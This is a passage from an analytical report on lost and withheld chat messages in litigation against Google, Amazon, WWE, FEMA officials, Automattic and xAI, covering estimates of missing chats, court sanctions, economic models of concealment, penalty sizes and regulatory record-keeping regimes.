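Neither Google nor its opponents can prove what the missing chats contained, but it is easier to estimate how many there were. The estimates all come from parties suing Google, who have used server logs, a comparison of chats from before and after Google stopped the deletion timer, the ratio of chats to emails, and stray copies of deleted messages. Most of these estimates measure the number of missing messages much better than their value as evidence.

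### Counting the missing messages

Google's chat system kept logs of employees' messages and of whether history was on. The states suing Google in Texas have useful logs for only five employees, including Sundar Pichai, for the 68 days from December 9, 2022, to February 14, 2023. The State of Texas says that none of the five ever turned history on, although Judge Donato held a hearing about missing chats in the middle of that period. The states' expert, Jacob Hochstetler, counted 21,269 messages in the logs and found that at least 18,566 (87%) were gone, according to Edelman. Pichai's loss rate was 96%. The 87% figure seems to include about a week after Google started saving these employees' chats, so the rate before then was probably higher.

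The states extrapolate from these five people to all 202 custodians in their case. They estimate that Google deleted about 20,000 messages per custodian per year, or between 2.8 million and 4 million a year in total. The logs imply about 20,000 a year for each of the five. But the five may not be typical, because they were prominent enough to be custodians in two large lawsuits, and a chief executive may chat much more or less than an engineer. The period also included the winter holidays, when people may chat more or less than usual. Many messages are only a word or two long, so even a lost conversation of 300 messages, like one of Pichai's, might have contained no useful evidence.

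Google reported that about 1.8% of its surviving Play Store chats were relevant. If the same share of the missing messages in the states' case were relevant, Google would still have deleted roughly 50,000 to 70,000 relevant messages a year. This estimate is rough because the two cases concern different businesses and the parties dispute what share of the deleted messages was relevant.

In the federal advertising case in Virginia, the plaintiffs compared the chats Google produced from before and after it stopped the timer in February 2023. Ben Edelman describes their chart as showing a sharp increase. The plaintiffs said the number of substantive chats rose eightfold for at least two trial witnesses, Nirmal Jayaram and George Levitte. If these two chatted at a steady rate, about seven in eight of their earlier substantive chats are missing, close to the loss rate in the Texas logs.

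That calculation assumes that nothing else changed, but the Justice Department had sued two weeks before Google stopped the timer, and the lawsuit may have given people in the advertising business more to discuss. The plaintiffs also decided which chats were substantive, and readers can't tell from the phrase "at least two" how the other witnesses' totals changed. The later chats are also not a reliable guide to how candid the earlier ones were, since people write more carefully when they know their chats are being saved. In December 2020 Chris LaSala, another trial witness, noticed that a colleague had turned history on and wrote "I should be careful now".

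Given how Google's timer worked, its reply that the plaintiffs had not shown any loss is hard to accept. Its argument that the missing chats may not have been relevant is stronger.

The Texas plaintiffs also compare chats with emails. Google has given them about 4.2 million emails but only 14,000 to 15,000 chat conversations, or roughly one conversation for every 290 emails. That looks very low, given that at least 13 witnesses testified to using chat daily, some for hundreds of messages a day. But nobody knows what the ratio should be, because one conversation can contain hundreds of messages, while mailboxes fill up with newsletters, automatic notices and repeated copies of the same thread.

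The dates of the surviving chats are also weaker evidence than they seem. Google produced one chat from 2011 and only a handful from 2012 to 2015. It concedes a duty to preserve chats from September 2019. Under its ordinary retention limits, most chats from 2011 to 2015 would already have been deleted by then, even with history on.

### What the surviving chats show

Surviving chats can show what employees discussed, which logs and ratios cannot. The largest batch produced late was the roughly 52,000 chats that Google handed over in February 2023 on Judge Donato's orders. That number does not show how many of the chats were relevant. Google had never deleted these chats, but handing them over late harmed the plaintiffs because their experts had already written their reports.

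The batch was more useful as a sample of how Google employees used chat, but it had the same bias as the 1.8% figure, because it contained only chats that survived.

Occasionally a deleted chat survives because someone copied it. In 2020 a Google employee pasted history-off chats involving a colleague, Haskell Garon, into an email. The plaintiffs in Virginia found the email and considered the chats relevant, but the chats were missing from Garon's files. This is better proof that relevant messages disappeared than any ratio. But Rule 37(e) offers no remedy for those messages, because a message with a surviving copy is not legally lost. The same applies to any deleted chat whose exact contents plaintiffs can prove, because they need a copy to prove them.

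Investigators could estimate how many chats were lost by collecting every chat that employees had pasted into emails or documents and checking how many of the originals were still in the chat files. The estimate would cover messages that somebody thought worth saving, which courts care about more than the total number of messages.

Some surviving chats break off at a revealing moment. In a 2020 chat with Aparna Pappu, a trial witness, a colleague wrote "I could see this being done in a way that leads to law suits" and then noticed that history was on, and the chat ended. It shows what worried the colleague, but not whether the conversation continued elsewhere or what anyone said.

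None of these methods can detect evidence that employees never wrote down. Google advised its employees to avoid words such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or sport, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Judge Mehta thought this training helped explain why the search case lacked the "nakedly anticompetitive communications" seen in earlier monopoly cases. An email written under that advice may still be in Google's archive, but nobody can tell what its author would have written without it.

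### Whether the missing messages changed any result

Plaintiffs won three major cases against Google without the missing chats. A jury found for Epic in December 2023, Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, and Judge Brinkema ruled against it on most of the claims in April 2025. The Epic verdict is the least informative about whether the chats mattered, because Donato allowed the jurors to hold the missing chats against Google and nobody knows whether they did. Mehta wrote that the sanctions the plaintiffs wanted "do not move the needle" on liability, because he could rule against Google without presuming anything about the deleted messages.

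He could do so because a monopoly case depends mainly on a company's market power and the effects of its conduct. The plaintiffs had the contracts under which Google paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default, along with payment records, market data and testimony from the companies it paid. The presumptions they sought because of the missing chats mostly concerned motive. In the *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*, the Department of Justice asked Mehta to presume that Google intended to maintain its monopoly and that its business justifications were pretexts. But contracts that shut out rivals can be illegal even if no one admits that was their purpose.

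The outcomes of these three cases are a poor guide to weaker ones. Investigators who find no incriminating messages may never sue, so a case that reaches trial usually has enough other evidence that they could plausibly win. Anyone who looks only at cases that reach trial will underestimate how much lost messages matter.

In January 2013 the FTC closed a long inquiry into whether Google had unfairly favored its own services in search results, without filing a lawsuit. It concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them and that any harm to rivals was incidental. That conclusion was partly a judgment about Google's purpose, and Google employees' chats had been off the record by default for more than four years. The missing chats might well have supported the FTC's conclusion, but nobody can now check.

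Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes testimony from Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, in a copyright lawsuit that the media company Viacom brought against Google's YouTube. Schmidt said he made the emails he read "go away as quickly as possible". Google co-founder Larry Page answered "I don't recall" 132 times. In 2013 the trial judge ruled for YouTube, partly because Viacom lacked the required evidence that YouTube knew about particular infringing clips, and the companies settled the next year. Schmidt's emails may never have mentioned individual clips, and other people may have kept copies. No court decided whether Google had broken its discovery duties in the case.

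Google also won some of the claims in the government cases. Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolized two advertising markets but rejected the claim about a third, for networks that buy ads on behalf of advertisers. The plaintiffs had asked her to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google on issues including how to define the markets. Chats showing which rivals worried Google's staff could have helped the plaintiffs on that issue, although economic evidence usually matters more.

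Brinkema also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Google's purchases of two advertising companies, DoubleClick and Admeld, were anticompetitive. Candid messages about why Google bought them would have been relevant, but Google completed the deals in 2008 and 2011, so its ordinary deletion policy would probably have removed most such chats long before the government sued.

In the search case, a group of states claimed that Google had deliberately delayed support for Microsoft's advertising features in SA360, a Google tool for buying ads on several search engines. Chats about the reasons for the delay would have been directly relevant to that claim. The claim might have failed even with them, because Mehta rejected it largely on the ground that a company generally has no duty to deal with a rival.

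Better evidence of motive might also have led to stronger remedies. In September 2026 Brinkema ordered Google to make its advertising tools work with rivals' products and to share data, the Department of Justice (2026) announced. But she refused to break up the business, calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She might have decided that only a sale would work if she had seen messages showing that executives planned to evade her orders. However, she had already seen many messages about avoiding discovery and still refused to order a sale.

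Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by American agencies to break up large technology companies, all of which failed. One of them, the FTC's case against Meta, shows that even very candid evidence of intent cannot make up for a lack of evidence of market power. The FTC had Mark Zuckerberg's 2008 email saying that "it is better to buy than compete", but it lost in November 2025 because the judge found that it had not proved that Meta held a monopoly at that time.

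The missing chats may matter more to the juries in New York, where publishers are suing Google over its advertising business. Judge Kevin Castel has allowed them to seek more than $3.2 billion in damages, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). Sawicki's *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats* (2025) reported Google's argument that the plaintiffs have not shown that it hid evidence amid the "mountains" of records it produced. By October 2026, Google was trying to pause the proceedings while it appealed the Virginia ruling, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

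### Which facts other evidence can prove

How much a lost message matters depends on what else could prove the same fact. If a company loses a contract, the other party probably has a copy. Prices appear in invoices and auction records, and software repositories usually record who changed the code and when. Economists can calculate market shares from data held by rivals, customers and research firms. These sources are often better evidence than a chat, since sales figures prove more about market share than an employee's guess does.

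Other evidence of intent, knowledge or dissent is much harder to find. Investigators can question employees under oath, but witnesses forget, and their accounts are difficult to challenge without a message from the time. A contract clause with no other plausible purpose can suggest what a company intended, and a former employee may be willing to talk. Objections are especially easy to lose, because formal documents usually record what a company decided and may omit who disagreed.

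Some of Google's surviving chats contain dissent. In 2016 an employee wrote that the "lowering of floors" on AdX, Google's advertising exchange, made him "sick". In a 2020 chat, someone questioned the lack of transparency in how Google structured its auctions. The states say the deleted chats contained evidence of intent, deception and knowledge that they cannot get from any other source. That claim is probably too strong, since they have millions of emails and can question the people who wrote them. But emails are least likely to replace chats as evidence on these subjects.

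A company's state of mind is often secondary in a monopoly case, but it can be the central question when a product has hurt people. A company may be liable for a defective product even if it did not know of the defect, but fraud claims, punitive damages and many criminal charges depend on what it knew and when. A safety regulator also needs to know whether the company concealed a danger or failed to notice it, because that affects how much the regulator should trust the company's future assurances.

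In November 2016 Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, told a colleague in an instant message that a flight-control program was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The program later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators could learn from code, simulator records and certification papers how the program worked and what Boeing had told the regulator. But the message was evidence that the chief technical pilot had noticed a discrepancy almost two years before the first crash. A 24-hour deletion timer would have erased it the next day, probably lawfully.

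What Forkner knew remained in dispute despite the message. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator, but a jury acquitted Forkner in 2022 after his lawyers argued that in the message he was describing a faulty simulator. Without the messages, prosecutors would have had much less evidence of what he knew.

An AI developer's stored test results could likewise prove that a model failed a safety test before release, but they might not show whether the managers who approved the release had read the results, or whether anyone had urged them to wait.

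## Whether penalties make deletion and over-withholding a losing bet

A company that expects its employees' messages to hurt it in court risks having an opponent read them or a judge learn that it deleted them. As far as the public record shows, judges have done little to Google and Amazon over lost or withheld records, and in two of Google's cases they did nothing. A simple calculation suggests that deletion could benefit a company even if judges were much harsher, because opponents can rarely prove why a message disappeared.

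### What the courts did to Google and Amazon

| Case | Judge and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Google (Play Store) | James Donato, 2023 | Google had to pay its opponents' costs of seeking sanctions, and jurors could hold the missing chats against it |
| United States v. Google (search) | Amit Mehta, August 2024 | No sanction |
| United States v. Google (advertising) | Leonie Brinkema, April 2025 | No sanction |
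| Texas-led and New York advertising suits against Google | Both sides argued over sanctions in 2025 | No reported ruling |
| FTC v. Amazon (Prime) | John Chun, June and July 2025 | 90 more days of discovery for the FTC, its costs for that work, limits on Amazon's use of late documents, and an admonition |
| FTC v. Amazon (antitrust) | John Chun, April 2026 | A sealed order granting part of the FTC's motion |

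Google's opponents in the Play Store litigation asked for more than $3 million in legal costs, according to JD Supra's *Lessons Learned from Google Litigation*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned that much profit about every 21 minutes in 2023. Judge Donato declined to end the case in the plaintiffs' favour over the missing chats, and waited to see the rest of the evidence before choosing a further sanction. His jury instruction in December 2023 did not require jurors to infer anything from the missing chats. He said in court that he would find out separately who at Google was responsible, but no individual appears to have been penalised.

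The Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the verdict against Google and a three-year injunction meant to restore competition, as JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* (2025) reported. The court refused to rehear the case in September 2025, according to Google's *Appendix* (2025) to its Supreme Court petition. Google filed the petition in October, and Google and Epic proposed a settlement in November.

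Mehta and Brinkema imposed no penalties because each could rule on Google's liability without presuming anything about the missing chats. Both said they were not excusing Google, and Mehta warned that it might not avoid penalties next time.

Their approach makes sense if the purpose of a sanction is to repair the harm to an opponent, since little harm remains when the plaintiff has won anyway. A judge who relies on an unnecessary inference also gives the losing company another ground for appeal. But the approach is poor at deterring deletion. A company with a weak defence loses on the surviving evidence and faces no further penalty for the deletion, and a company whose opponents never find enough evidence to sue faces no penalty at all. Sanctions matter mainly in close cases, and a company deciding whether to leave a deletion timer on can't know which of its cases will be close.

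Judges have been lenient about privilege too. Chun's orders in the Prime case mostly gave the FTC the time and documents it should have had earlier. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents in the litigation over social media and teenagers. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", an abbreviation used in privilege logs. The hats may have been a joke, but if the complaint was justified, having to re-review 300 documents is a mild consequence.

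### Three disputes over intent in 2026

Judges in three other cases in 2026 considered messages that executives or officials had lost or allegedly lost. Two of the judges imposed serious sanctions, mainly because they could see when people had changed their deletion timers.

Investors in World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) sued over its 2023 merger with the company behind the Ultimate Fighting Championship. They claimed that Vince McMahon, who controlled WWE, had steered the sale to his friend Ari Emanuel in return for a job at the merged company and help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct. McMahon and other executives had discussed company business on Signal. The messages were gone, but a forensic examination of McMahon's phone and tablet showed who had changed each disappearing-message timer and when.

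Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, compared the timing of those changes with the events of the sale. On August 5, 2022, the Justice Department asked WWE for information about the alleged misconduct, and WWE's president, Nick Khan, set his chat with McMahon to delete messages after an hour. Five days later, McMahon's daughter Stephanie did the same on the day she, her father and Khan discussed a deal with Emanuel over lunch. All of them had received a notice in June telling them to turn off automatic deletion. Khan testified that he had "no idea" why he had written "Langis", which is Signal spelled backwards. The executives also said they did not understand Signal's settings, which Laster found impossible to believe given how often they had changed them.

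Delaware's version of Rule 37(e) allows the heaviest sanctions for recklessness, which it defines as conscious awareness that one's conduct may destroy evidence, so Laster did not have to decide whether anyone meant to hide evidence. The federal rule requires intent for those sanctions. Laster presumed five facts against the defendants, including that McMahon had decided to pursue the deal before WWE began its formal review of possible sales, and required clear and convincing evidence to rebut them. The defendants had argued that a few missing messages could not matter when two companies alone had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster answered that nobody knew how many messages were missing, and that people who delete selectively probably delete the most revealing ones.

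That ruling came on May 26. The two sides settled on June 7, the day before the trial was due to start, according to Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Reach Deal With Investors to End UFC Merger Suit* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the merger was unfair. The investors had wanted hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bloomberg Government's *WWE Merger Trial Taken Off Calendar, Sparing McMahon for Now* described McMahon as "hobbled" by the sanctions. The timing suggests that the presumptions improved the investors' bargaining position, though many cases settle just before trial even when no evidence has been lost.

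In the second dispute, unions and local governments sued over a plan to halve the staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and senior officials turned out to have discussed FEMA business in disappearing Signal messages. Law & Crime's *DOJ lawyers were 'willfully blind' to or 'knowingly' hid 'extensive' discovery violations* reported in June that the government admitted it should have kept the messages but called the loss grossly negligent at most. On the government's account, the plaintiffs were not entitled to a presumption.

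Judge Susan Illston found on September 11 that Trump officials had intentionally destroyed evidence. According to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Goon Deliberately Destroyed Evidence*, Karen Evans, who had led FEMA, shortened the deletion timer on a group chat from four weeks to one on March 11, a day after staff were reminded to preserve messages. She was already a defendant, and the plaintiffs had an emergency motion pending. Burris's *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle* quotes Illston's view that Evans "should have known better" because she had once been in charge of records preservation at FEMA's parent department. Another official, Joseph Guy, wiped his chats by reinstalling Signal while under a court order to search his phone.

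Illston presumed that the lost messages would have hurt the government and barred it from relying on hindsight testimony that there had been no plan to cut the staff. The bar on testimony may matter more, because it stops a party from deleting the record and then filling the gap with its own witnesses' memories. Raw Story's *Trump suffers lawsuit defeat after judge slams staffing plan* (2026) reported that she ruled for the plaintiffs on part of their case the same day. She also had documents showing that Evans had started with the target for cuts and worked backward to justify it, so the presumption may not have decided the result. Burris says Illston imposed no consequences on Evans or Guy, which fits the other reports only if it means personal ones, since the penalties for what officials did with their own phones fell on the government.

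In the third dispute, the judge doubted that there was anything to punish. WP Engine, which hosts websites built with WordPress software, is suing Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg. In July 2026, WP Engine asked for sanctions over messages on WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram. *WPE's Motion for Sanctions for Defendants' Spoliation of Evidence* (2026) alleges that Automattic expected litigation by July 19, 2024, the date of a draft legal threat listed in Automattic's privilege log. Two months after that date, Mullenweg publicly advised people sending him information from inside companies: "Use a personal phone, Signal with disappearing messages, etc."

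WP Engine asked the judge to dismiss seven of Automattic's counterclaims and to tell jurors that they must presume the missing messages showed an intent to extort. In April a magistrate judge had said that WP Engine "plausibly contends" that Mullenweg deleted relevant documents or let them disappear (Eslinger, 2026, *WordPress Judge Calls Deleted Message Claims 'Concerning'*). Automattic replied in August that the messages were personal (Montti, 2026, *Automattic Fires Back At WP Engine's Motion For Sanctions*). In October the judge was leaning towards refusing sanctions. He called Mullenweg's post "admittedly problematic" but did not see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence (WPNEWS, 2026, *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic*). There appears to have been no final ruling by early December.

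The post is weaker evidence than it seems because it does not show what Mullenweg did with his own messages about WP Engine. He was telling sources how to protect themselves from their employers, as a journalist might. By contrast, the devices or the chats recorded McMahon's colleagues and Evans changing particular timers on particular days.

Outcomes in other Signal cases vary just as widely. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which represents WP Engine, lists a 2025 decision in which the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a man's lawsuit, partly because he had deleted Signal messages about the case and kept changing his explanation. It also lists a 2023 ruling in which a Seattle judge found no spoliation by plaintiffs who had used Signal.

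These rulings offer little help against a company like Google, whose default setting deleted chats without anyone changing a timer. A company that wanted to hide its messages would learn from these cases to set a short deletion timer early and not change it.

### Why silence does not give a company away

Economists have an argument that hiding bad evidence should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, mainly about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The same argument applies to companies and investigators.

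Suppose ten companies each hold a file of messages, and the files range from 1 (harmless) to 10 (damning). Each company can show its file or stay silent, and an investigator can check that a file is genuine. If the investigator treats every silent company as average, at 5.5, companies 1 to 5 will show their files to avoid looking worse than they are. The average among the silent companies is now 8, so companies 6 and 7 show theirs. That raises the average to 9, so company 8 does the same. The average is then 9.5, so company 9 shows its file too. Only company 10 is still silent, so the investigator can infer that its file is the most damning. Economists call this unravelling.

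It depends on the investigator knowing that each silent company has a file. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news can stay hidden when an observer thinks a silent party may have nothing to disclose. If ten more companies lost their files innocently, through timers that ran before any dispute, and those files were typical, averaging 5.5, then companies 1 to 6 still show their files, but 7 to 10 now do better by staying silent. The investigator can infer only that the fourteen silent companies average about 6.4, while the four that are hiding something average 8.5. The innocent companies make those four look better than they are, and come under some unfair suspicion themselves.

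Federal law makes unravelling even less likely, because Rule 37(e) forbids the suspicious inference without a finding of intent. Courts also generally refuse to let jurors hold a valid privilege claim against a company, because people would hesitate to consult lawyers if doing so made them look guilty. These rules protect innocent parties but also help guilty ones.

How much harm that protection does depends on how many of the companies with missing messages are innocent. A harsh presumption would punish many innocent companies if most messages are lost through carelessness or routine deletion. But if companies with damaging messages are much more likely to lose them, the protection mostly rewards hiding evidence. Nobody has good figures on this. Delaware's recklessness standard is a reasonable compromise because it spares a party that made an ordinary mistake, but not one that knew the deletion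 timer could destroy evidence and left it running.

In *Evidence Tampering* (2004), the law professor Chris Sanchirico judged tampering rules by how well they discourage the original wrongdoing, not only by whether they make trials more accurate. American law regulates tampering much more strictly once litigation is under way, which leaves companies a good deal of freedom beforehand over what evidence they create and keep. In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), he pointed out that heavier penalties can also lead wrongdoers to spend more on not getting caught. A company that fears sanctions for deleting chats may respond by preserving them or by telling managers to use the phone instead.

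### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a company would have to pay $1 billion if it lost a lawsuit. With its messages in evidence, it has a 70% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $700 million. Without them, the chance falls to 50%. If the company illegally deletes the messages after its duty to preserve them has begun, there is a 30% chance that the opponent will prove it did so on purpose. These numbers are invented.

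If the proof merely restores the 70% chance of losing and adds $5 million in legal costs, the expected loss has two parts:

- **Not proved:** 70% × $500 million = $350 million
- **Proved:** 30% × ($700 million + $5 million) = $211.5 million

The total is $561.5 million, so deletion saves the company $138.5 million on average. With a penalty of only $5 million, the chance of proof would have to be almost 98% before deletion stopped saving money.

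Harsher sanctions help less than one might expect.

| What happens if the opponent proves intentional deletion | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The company never deletes the messages | $700 million |
| The 70% chance of losing returns, plus $5 million in costs | $561.5 million |
| An adverse inference raises the chance of losing to 90% | $620 million |
| The company loses automatically | $650 million |
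| The 70% chance returns, plus a $467 million penalty | About $700 million |

Even an automatic loss, the most severe sanction in a civil case, would not deter this company. It would have to expect proof at least 40% of the time. The general formula for the extra penalty needed, once proof has restored the original odds, is

penalty = (chance of escaping proof ÷ chance of proof) × what the lost messages were worth

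Here the messages were worth $200 million (20% of $1 billion) and the chance of escaping proof was 70%, so the penalty comes to about $467 million.

American civil judges have little power to impose a penalty like that. Rule 37(e) lists no fines, even for intentional destruction. In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), a family who had sued over a failed tyre learned after settling that Goodyear had withheld test results. The trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million in legal fees. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, because a judge using inherent power in a civil case can make a party pay only the fees its misconduct caused. To punish a party beyond that, the judge must give it the protections of a criminal case.

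Over-withholding is easier to deter because the documents still exist. If an opponent had an 80% chance of exposing unjustified privilege claims in the same case, and the documents then came out in time for trial, the penalty needed to deter over-withholding would fall to $50 million. That is still much more than the cost of a few months' extra discovery. The calculation also assumes that late documents are as useful as early ones, which they often aren't.

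The example is most sensitive to how much the messages matter. If they would raise the chance of losing by two percentage points instead of twenty, the penalty needed to deter deletion would be about $47 million. If they made no difference, as Mehta in effect thought about the presumptions in the search case, deleting them would gain the company nothing. But executives who delete messages don't know how a judge will see the case years later, so they have to act on what they fear the messages will do.

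It also leaves out several harms to the company. A judge who catches a party destroying evidence may stop believing its witnesses, and other judges and regulators may hear about it. A company that deletes messages also loses the ones that would have helped its case. Employees can go to prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, although prosecutors would have to prove their intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Companies settle most cases, and a sanctions ruling raises the amount they pay. In 2023, some months after Donato's finding, Google agreed to pay $700 million to settle the states' claims about its Play Store. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the chats affected that figure.

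The example leaves out other factors that make deletion more attractive. The same auto-delete timer can protect a company in many lawsuits at once, and the best result for the company is that nobody finds enough evidence to sue. The executives who benefit may have left by the time a court imposes any penalty.

A very large penalty would also frighten innocent companies. If judges wrongly found intent in 2% of cases where a company had lost evidence innocently, a $467 million penalty would cost each such company an average of more than $9 million. Some would respond by keeping everything, an expensive practice that the 2015 amendment was meant to discourage. Raising the chance of proof is therefore better than raising the penalty. If that chance rose to 50%, the necessary penalty in the example would fall from $467 million to $200 million, and at 90% it would be about $22 million.

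Google's behaviour suggests that litigation pressure has some effect. In February 2023, while Donato was considering sanctions, it stopped the deletion timer for employees under a hold in the Play Store case. *The New York Times* reported in November 2024 that Google had since begun saving everyone's chats by default. Google evidently thought the old policy had become too risky. But the change could not stop employees from moving to other apps, and according to the same report, some responded by setting up a WhatsApp group to talk secretly.

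### Regimes that punish the missing record itself

Some regulators avoid having to prove intent by making it an offence not to keep records. American stockbroking firms must keep messages about their business for at least three years, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. If a banker discusses a deal by personal text message and the firm doesn't save the message, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't have to show that it was damaging or that anyone wanted to hide it.

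The SEC began a large campaign against these "off-channel" messages in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay it $125 million. The bank paid another $75 million to the regulator of commodity markets. In September 2022 the SEC collected $1.1 billion from 16 firms in one day. By the autumn of 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. It did not fine one of them, Qatalyst Partners, because Qatalyst had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. That gave other firms a reason to report themselves, which the ordinary law on lost evidence does little to provide.

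Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the campaign in 2024, arguing that firms could not achieve perfect compliance however hard they tried, and asked the agency to rethink its approach. In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, a group of 12 firms agreed to pay about $63 million. The SEC appears to have brought no comparable group of cases since. The duty to keep the messages remains, but its effect depends on enforcement, which can change with an election.

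A strict duty suits securities firms because they need registration to operate and already run archives to comply with it. Extending it to every message at every American company would be expensive and would lose the privacy and security benefits of deletion. A narrower duty could cover particular decisions, such as approving a product after a failed safety test. But regulators would have to define those decisions clearly, and employees could still discuss them aloud.

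The European Commission can fine a company for obstructing an inspection without first proving that it broke competition law. In June 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that inspectors had arrived. It was the Commission's first fine for deleting messages on a phone application. After a 50% reduction for cooperation, the fine was 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, compared with a legal maximum of 1%.

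Because the fine depends on revenue, it grows with the company. For Alphabet, 0.15% of 2023 revenue would have been about $460 million, which happens to be almost exactly the penalty needed in the example, and the maximum would have been over $3 billion. An existing legal system can therefore impose penalties of the necessary size. However, the Commission's case was easy to prove because an employee had deleted messages by hand during an inspection. A timer that a company had set years earlier would be much harder to treat as obstruction.

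American antitrust agencies have tried to make intent easier to prove. Their January 2024 preservation letters and demands explicitly mention ephemeral messaging. Announcing them, a Justice Department official said that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance", and warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. An Amazon executive said he thought a hold notice did not cover Signal. A company that receives one of the new letters will find it harder to leave its executives with that belief.

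The new wording created no new penalty, and it does nothing about messages that disappeared before a letter arrived. It helps by raising the chance of proof. Even if it raised that chance from 30% to 50%, the company in the example would still have to expect a $200 million penalty to be deterred, many times the legal costs that Google's opponents asked for over the Play Store chats.

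## What AI developers have done in litigation so far

Opponents have accused AI developers, like older technology companies, of using disappearing messages and claiming legal privilege over an awkward explanation. OpenAI says that Elon Musk's company xAI destroyed messages, while Apple and a group of authors have separately complained about OpenAI's own records. Most of these claims are still allegations. The firmest rulings concern which records a company must hand over, and none of those described below penalises a developer for losing evidence.

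### xAI and disappearing messages

In June 2024, Apple announced that it would build OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, into the iPhone's software. On August 25, 2025, Musk's social network company, X Corp., and his AI company, xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that the arrangement illegally shut out competitors. OpenAI says the arrangement is not exclusive and did not harm xAI.

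In a brief filed on February 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents. Its main evidence is a sworn statement by a former chief financial officer of xAI, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works for OpenAI. He described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". He said that John Hering, an xAI investor and a friend of Musk, told him to use them as soon as he was hired. The former executive and Musk discussed business only on Signal and XChat, X's encrypted messaging service, and Musk set the messages to delete within a week. The messages covered xAI's strategy and finances and Grok's performance against ChatGPT. According to the former executive, messages with more sensitive information had shorter timers.

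The witness works for xAI's opponent, so he has an obvious reason to help it, and he spent less than four months at xAI. But he was describing his own conversations, and xAI could check much of what he said. Signal leaves markers when someone changes the disappearing-message timer, and these may show whether he is right.

The former executive's statement is better evidence that messages disappeared than of why they did. He said that Musk chose short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved", which OpenAI treats as proof that Musk wanted to keep them from opponents in court. But someone running an AI company might equally choose short timers, and shorter ones for more sensitive messages, for fear of hackers, leaks to the press or rivals who hire away staff. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that xAI's employees had recognised the "litigation sensitivity" of particular messages, but the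 passages they quoted from the former executive mention only sensitivity, not litigation.

OpenAI has a stronger point about litigation holds. Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in another case throughout the executive's time at xAI, and he did not recall anyone telling him to preserve anything for it. A finance chief is an obvious custodian in a dispute about competition and damages. If xAI sent him no hold notice, it would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve his messages, whatever its reason for using the timers. Under Rule 37(e), that failure alone would let a judge remedy any harm to OpenAI, but not impose the heaviest sanctions.

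The two sides could also disagree about when xAI's duty to preserve evidence began. A plaintiff decides when to sue, so it usually expects the lawsuit before the defendant does. OpenAI argues for June 10, 2024, the day Apple announced the arrangement, because Musk responded by threatening to ban Apple devices at his companies. That date looks too early, since a threat to ban devices doesn't show that he expected to sue. The summer of 2025 is much easier to defend. Musk publicly promised "immediate legal action" less than three weeks after the finance chief left, and lawyers seldom prepare an antitrust complaint that quickly.

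The WWE executives pleaded ignorance about Signal's timers, but X Corp. would find it hard to do the same about XChat's because it built the service. Musk advertised XChat's "vanishing messages" in June 2025. It is less clear whether X could have saved its employees' XChat messages centrally, because encryption can prevent a service's operator from reading messages sent through it.

OpenAI asked the judge to order xAI's and X's executives to stop using disappearing messages for business and to certify that they had stopped. It also asked for a neutral forensic inspector and a special master to investigate what was missing. Under its proposal, the judge would consider sanctions, which could include dismissing the lawsuit, only after those steps.

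### What earlier courts said about Musk

In its brief, OpenAI calls Musk a "recidivist spoliator", meaning a repeat destroyer of evidence. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Musk*, the 2022 case in which Twitter sued to make him complete his purchase of the company. The Delaware court wrote that it was "forced to conclude" that custodians on Musk's side had probably let Signal delete relevant messages automatically, and that nobody could recover them. Musk bought Twitter three weeks later, so the case never went to trial, where the loss could have counted against him.

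A court did make that finding, and it should have put Musk and his lawyers on notice about Signal's timers. But the finding is narrower than OpenAI's label. The court said only that the deletion was likely, and in the quoted passage it did not say that anyone meant to hide evidence. The finding also concerned a different dispute, before Musk founded xAI.

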